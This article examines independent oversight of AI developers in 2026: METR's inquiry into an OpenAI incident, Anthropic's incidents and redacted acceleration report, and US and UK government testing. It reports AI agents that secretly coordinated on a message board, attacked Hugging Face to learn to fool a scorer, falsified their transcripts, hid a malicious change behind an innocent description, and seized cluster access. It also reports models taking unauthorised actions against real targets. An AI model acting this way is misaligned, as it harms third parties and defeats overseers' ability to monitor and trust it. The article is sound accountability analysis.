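The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had been leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. METR received the full set of messages only late on the last day. In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions.

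On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial additional time. OpenAI also invited the investigators back for two days to clear up their questions about the data.

During that visit METR tested how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, METR could trace only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

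OpenAI then invited the investigators back for another two days and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these, and their total came to about 1,300. METR ran its test again and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and probably the right agent for six more.

METR had no equivalent of the full list of detainees that the ICRC demands, but the random sample of messages served a similar purpose. Random sampling is a good technique for any evaluator that has to work with records the company has selected.

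Some agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts by making one command look like another. The investigators learned this only on the third visit, so a report based on the two days originally planned would have missed it. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale.

OpenAI deserves credit for checking METR's test and then fixing the problem. But METR had no right to a second or third visit, and if OpenAI had refused them, the investigation would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

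Three people also could not read all the material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the reading. These analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent in the attack submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with an innocent description, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

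METR ran twelve automated searches for important kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts. It did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, including the one that looked for agents evading security checks. More days on site would have helped with this, but not with the problem of using a model that was itself under investigation to analyse the transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines might have provided a second opinion without showing confidential transcripts to a competitor.

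### What the public learned

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that METR published its 91-page report. The numbers of agents came from METR and Redwood. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, but without saying how many agents had taken part.

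METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers to the test, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of making contact.

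OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on ordinary cheating. It calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes agents that continued because of the imagined scorer. METR says that its investigation partly informed OpenAI's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two accounts were fully independent.

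METR found that no agent in its transcripts warned a human, although its search identified between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered it. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its own servers, which is a good argument for letting outsiders read reasoning text after an incident.

Forlini noted that OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary, OpenAI told each agent to use one specific weakness in its target and warned that any other method would fail.

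### What stayed out of scope

The investigators examined the agents' behavior but had no mandate to examine OpenAI's conduct. The public depends mostly on the company's own account of what it did.

According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents using messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and OpenAI restarted its tests within days. An outside investigator would want to know who had seen what, whether anyone had raised an alarm and why it had gone no further. METR could not pursue these questions and saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

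Between 13 and 19 July, after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR's investigation also did not cover this, or whether the agents had attacked targets unconnected with Hugging Face. METR did not assess OpenAI's internal inquiry or planned fixes, see OpenAI's report before publication, or check the report's claims.

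OpenAI says it also worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding. Their check may have been thorough, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's description of it.

OpenAI described the METR and Redwood work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues". This is accurate as long as readers notice that the phrase limits the investigation's scope. Those who remember only that there was an independent investigation will think outsiders checked far more than they did.

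### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a note on how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of agents acting against their users' intentions and to investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would examine what had motivated the agents, how training had produced those motives and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

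| What METR's note called for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
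| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

Not having the model seriously limited the investigation. OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the situation with small changes, which is the most direct way to learn whether the agents would have done something worse. METR's note included that question and the question of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, but neither was among the seven agreed questions.

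METR's note did allow for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and the OpenAI investigation fits that description well. Within a month and a half of the attack, it had given the public a good account of one week. But by 23 November METR had listed no fuller investigation of the incident among its publications, so outsiders still had no independent account of how training had produced the behaviour.

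### The worry about future invitations

OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the result. An air accident investigator would not accept such terms from an airline. Unlike such an investigator, though, METR needed the company's permission to start work. If METR had insisted on everything in its note, the public might have got only OpenAI's 37 pages.

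METR wrote in a footnote that it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. It said this had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

This argument is stronger for some concessions than for others. Accepting a narrow scope did limited harm, because METR listed what it left out and readers can allow for the gaps. Judgement calls about wording and redactions are harder to excuse, because readers cannot see which sentences METR softened or which redactions it chose not to contest. In its footnote, METR comes close to confirming Bak-Coleman's criticism about the hope of future access.

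There is also some evidence that companies are less easily scared off than METR feared. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Within two weeks of the Hugging Face report, Anthropic agreed to an investigation of its own incidents. METR's restraint may have reassured both companies. But OpenAI was already under public pressure to explain itself when it invited METR in, and a company in that position needs a credible outsider, so METR may have had more bargaining power than it used.

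### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder and could publish what it found. The public learned of Anthropic's incidents because the company searched its own records and chose to disclose the results.

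At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for an independent review by METR. By 9 September, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement with much more generous terms than OpenAI's. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

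The inquiry led to the discovery of a fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found in it an incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It might not have looked at those records again if it hadn't had to prepare them for an outsider.

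Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that the real internet was part of a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written about its own beliefs. It now thought that Claude had been reckless, and biased towards reading the evidence as signs of a simulation. Anyone who relied on the first account would have been misled for about six weeks, though Anthropic apparently did not intend to deceive.

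METR's publication list contained no report on these incidents as of 23 November, almost eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. METR may have used the option to extend, or it may have finished and been waiting for Anthropic to review a draft.

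## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, and Parliament's request for the full text

In the autumn of 2026, METR also worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, outsiders may have less time with each new model to notice a problem. METR published its findings on 5 November in a heavily redacted report. Three weeks later, a committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the full text.

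### Promises and private bargaining

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

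In private, both companies were asking for more control than this. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises what two anonymous people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The two sources may have had a side in the negotiation, but neither company fully denied their account.

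Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work. Whatever the reason for it, this is editorial control over the evaluators who are probably least able to resist it. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

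Stan also mentions that some AI companies already use a contract that lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. So at least some developers seem able to accept much looser terms.

The September promises were also narrower than they sounded. Amodei mentioned key findings but not the evidence for them, so Anthropic could keep that promise in November and still redact heavily.

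METR set out its terms on 14 October, the day after the Reuters report. A company may redact any non-public information it wants to withhold. As METR described the terms when it applied them to Anthropic, it may disclose that the company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Readers of METR's pilot earlier in the year had less information, because the four participating companies could have withdrawn silently and METR noted only some of the redactions.

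### Eleven weeks inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had workspace in the company's offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

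By then METR had been studying the acceleration question at Anthropic for nine weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and used free model access from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR saw far more data than an outsider could collect: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and the computing power used for training, employee surveys, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts of a future model's performance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, so this part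 of its work was closer to an audit of records than to a test of a model.

### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

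The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
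| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR found that most alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the index can show.

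METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

The internal data mattered to the estimate because METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, somebody could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and then gone back to its old pace. The newer internal models make that harder to believe.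 Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's finding is a little more believable because it was not what the team expected.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold.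 METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may show nothing useful.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of METR's conclusions, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. For anyone deciding whether to regulate, this may matter more than the exact pace in October.

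### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power through better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

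These cuts weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can debate the benchmark trend because METR published its main estimate, the alternatives and a chart that includes internal models. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that no foreseeable bottleneck would slow the company down.

Trust in METR's honesty does not fully solve this. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

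Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### The private and public versions of Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic had already answered the same question publicly in its August 2026 risk report, which described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. In it, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

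The public sentence matched the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But a reader would have concluded that the acceleration was clearly below two, when Anthropic was privately unsure. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The missing sentence contains no method or measurement, so it is hard to see what a competitor could have learned from it.

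Anthropic's safety policy sets a two-part threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) quotes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. A company that writes "not yet by a factor of 2" is saying that it hasn't reached this threshold.

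METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic told potential investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's comparison period differs slightly from the one in the policy, so this is a judgement rather than a simple reading of the number.

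METR had warned about this gap in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It objected that the section overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a no.

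In October, private evidence also changed METR's view of how well Anthropic monitors its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes discussed the monitoring in METR's review of what Anthropic had written about misalignment in high-stakes settings. After seeing examples left out of the public version of the risk report, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not redact the review, so readers learned of this conclusion even though they could not see the examples.

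METR agreed in that October review that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. Two weeks later, it estimated that those capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the evidence on how quickly they are growing is some of the most important safety evidence Anthropic has, and most of it is redacted.

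### The committee's letters

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full, unredacted METR report and the basis for the redactions.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied to Byrne on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called them serious. White said Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

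Byrne replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there were reasons not to publish the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning supported the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the deadline had not passed.

Byrne's second letter is a better test of Anthropic's explanation than the first. If the only problem is that rivals would learn something, Anthropic can avoid it by sharing a confidential copy with a parliamentary committee, which does not train AI models, as long as the committee keeps the copy secret.

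Anthropic may doubt that it would. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. The case is not a close match, because that committee had made the founder of another company hand the documents over and had not promised Facebook confidentiality. But it does show that a committee may decide the public interest outweighs a company's claim to secrecy. Anthropic could ask for safeguards, such as a supervised reading room with no copies allowed. White's letter offered no such safeguards and gave no date after which the material would be old enough to release.

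The committee would also have trouble using what it read. Members of Parliament are unlikely to settle a question that METR's and Anthropic's researchers are unsure about. But they could bring in specialists from the government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, and they could at least check whether METR described the redacted material fairly.

Mowshowitz would prefer the US Congress to demand the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. He wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if METR could not have published otherwise. These positions are compatible, because a company can negotiate with a visiting evaluator over what to publish and still have to give the full text to a legislature that can compel it.

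### What rivals would learn

Cotra and Anthropic agree that competitors read what evaluators publish. Anthropic sees this as the reason to redact, but Cotra, in her September essay on transparent evidence, sees it as one of the main reasons to publish.

Cotra argues that AI companies will need to copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them on their own systems. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is very difficult, both socially and legally, and attempts to do so have not gone well. Researchers at one company therefore learn mostly from what another publishes, and Cotra says those documents rarely include enough practical detail. She adds that publication lets outside scientists take part, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. It also makes evaluators show their evidence and methods, so other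 people can tell a tough investigator from a friendly one.

She does not expect perfect openness. METR itself did not publish the prompts or code it used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and she accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property.

Her argument is very strong for evidence about safeguards. A detailed example of something Anthropic's monitoring missed could help Google or OpenAI look for the same weakness, but it would do little to help them train a stronger model. The examples behind METR's October criticism seem to be of this kind. A company might reasonably delay publication until it had fixed the weakness, since an attacker could use it too, but that wouldn't justify permanent secrecy.

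The acceleration evidence is different because the facts needed to assess the risk may also help someone increase it. Suppose the redacted pages show that one training method produced most of the recent progress. An outside scientist would need to know that to judge whether the progress will continue, but a competitor could use it to decide what to invest in. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore about safety as well as commerce. Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a reason not to help other companies catch up.

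But Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at the time, also gains from this secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. The published headline finding may itself do some of the harm that the redactions are supposed to prevent. A rival that reads that Anthropic is improving twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI, learns that automating research works and that it may be falling behind. That could lead the rival to move faster even without the details.

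Some of the redacted material probably did need to stay private, but it is much harder to believe that all of it did, and readers can't tell from METR's account which items those were. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. In its earlier reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR had said publicly which of the company's redactions it thought were justified. A similar judgment on the November redactions would have been useful, particularly if METR could have named a few it thought unnecessary.

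### Companies that choose their own evaluators

Anthropic chose METR to do this assessment. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says an independent evaluator cannot hold shares in the company or depend on it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides whether its inspectors meet them.

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received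 an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

People in the industry reply, correctly, that AI research is a small field and that people who can assess a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one. The alternatives have problems too. Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen have fewer ties to the AI safety world, but they sell services to the sort of companies they would evaluate. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would expose a company's secrets to its rivals.

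METR's conclusions suggest that Anthropic did not pick it for leniency. METR found that Anthropic might have crossed a safety threshold that the company said it had not reached. It also disclosed how much evidence was missing, and noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. A friendlier evaluator could have accepted "not yet by a factor of 2". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. METR clearly had the expertise, but nobody else can repeat its assessment without Anthropic's permission.

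Anthropic's power over the questions is a bigger problem than its choice of METR. The original plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as the labour involved or the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been dropped, but it could not carry on without Anthropic's data, so only Anthropic can report how it divides its computing power.

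## Government testing in the United States and Britain

Governments can also inspect AI developers confidentially. The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, and discusses the results with the developer. These bodies also report to their governments, which decide how much to make public. Neither body has a legal right to inspect developers, so both depend on the companies' consent.

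### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it as the government's main testing unit.

It published some of its work. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on their tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without permission because anyone could download them.

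In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, CAISI would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies. The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not give this reason; its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Rivalry may also have played a part, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

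Security is a decent reason to withhold some details of test results. A report on which model is best at breaking into bank software would help a criminal choose one, and developers could train on any test questions it contained. But CAISI could publish a conclusion without the prompts that led to it. Developers already publish their own results on dangerous capabilities when they release a model, so stopping all government reports mainly deprives the public of an independent check on those results.

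### A framework that only participants may read

The executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, White House staff briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others on the finished document. The administration did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

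People familiar with the talks have disclosed some of the framework's contents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks for that decision may be classified. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the company's employees have limited use of it.

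If the reports are right, that last rule goes further than anything METR has negotiated, because it restricts how a company uses its own unreleased model. But it would apply for at most the last month before launch, so the review could easily miss an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework private and did not answer the same question from Semafor. At the August meeting, officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

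The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of a review than for test results. The government might reasonably hide the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, but it is hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, which agency runs it or how a company can challenge the outcome. Even the ICRC works under published rules. In the American case, the rules are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials follow them.

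Semafor reported concern in the industry that smaller companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their makers could benefit from facing fewer obstacles, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials, though CAISI can test those anyway.

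In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories included conservative and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer groups Public Citizen and Free Press (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued in their letter that secrecy was undemocratic, would reduce public trust in the government and could entrench the largest AI companies. They also wanted Congress to see the framework. Earlier that month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

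The arrangement may also be less voluntary than the document says. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Cato Institute noted that it gave no public explanation. Anthropic had to block both models for all users, and they did not return until 1 July. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". A company that has seen a competitor suddenly forced to withdraw its newest models has a strong reason to volunteer.

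### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, at the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models. No British law requires them to do this, so the institute negotiates access with each developer. It sometimes gets very little time for testing, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

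The institute can still get much more access than a customer. In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it ran models with key safety filters switched off and with internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan's report mentions fake identities on the software site GitHub, deceptive emails and attempts to manipulate the people who maintain real software.

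The institute published these findings and named the models, although the findings embarrassed both companies and the institute, which had connected the models to the internet. It also said that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had attacked real targets. By publishing, the institute warned other testers about a danger without giving criminals much help. In Washington, by contrast, officials had reportedly stopped publication two months earlier, partly out of concern about a Mythos model.

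The British institute was less open at first. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colour, so readers learned something about the state of the technology but could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards. The institute keeps the details of its test methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them, and it leaves proprietary and security-sensitive material out of its publications. Unlike METR, it answers to ministers, who also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

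In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) gave no reason for the decision, but reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The refusal came about a month after the findings on Mythos 5, though Semafor did not connect the two. Anthropic was still allowing some outside scrutiny, and announced METR's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents on the same day as Semafor's report.

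The institute could not require Anthropic to provide access, and it had no power to fine the company or delay the release. Testing the public version afterwards would have come too late to influence the launch. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. But when a company can skip a safety check for one model, the check is least dependable for the model the company is most nervous about.

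Britain may also come to depend on American permission for early access to models. The US framework gives this access to unnamed "trusted partners", and Axios could not establish whether they would include any foreign government.

### Two proposals for compulsory inspection

Two American proposals would replace consent with a legal duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. Anthropic wrote the second, a draft bill that it circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October.

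| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | A government-licensed evaluator for the largest developers, and an unlicensed auditor for all large developers | An evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department and certifies itself |
| What the company must show | Unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary | Its models and safety practices |
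| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy of the report | Summaries of test results, under Anthropic's June proposal |
| What happens on refusal | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and a court order to comply | Fines tied to global revenue, under Anthropic's June proposal |

The entries about Anthropic's June proposal come from an earlier policy paper. Quartz (2026) described the revenue-based penalties in that paper. Anthropic says its draft bill puts the paper's ideas into legislative language.

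### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, these thresholds let smaller companies avoid needless paperwork.

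The bill would require every large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the plan. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer could make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking, but it could not withhold information that the audit reasonably required.

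Very large developers would also need continuous assessment by an evaluator with a licence from the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, and not just whether it keeps to its own plan. It would examine models that only employees use, and it would report at least every six months, in these steps:

1. The evaluator sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, and describes any important limit on what it could see.
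2. Within 14 days, the company tells the evaluator what it will do about the problems.
3. Within a further seven days, the evaluator gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department the main findings and that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

This procedure would prevent developers from withdrawing silently, which METR's pilot allowed. The department could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident, so an investigation like the one at OpenAI would no longer require the developer's invitation.

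The redaction rules are better than the ones METR has accepted, but they still favour the company. The company could remove trade secrets, and Anthropic would probably describe much of what it cut from METR's November report that way. But it would have to describe and justify each type of redaction and remove no more than was reasonably necessary. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought too broad, but the evaluator and the public could not.

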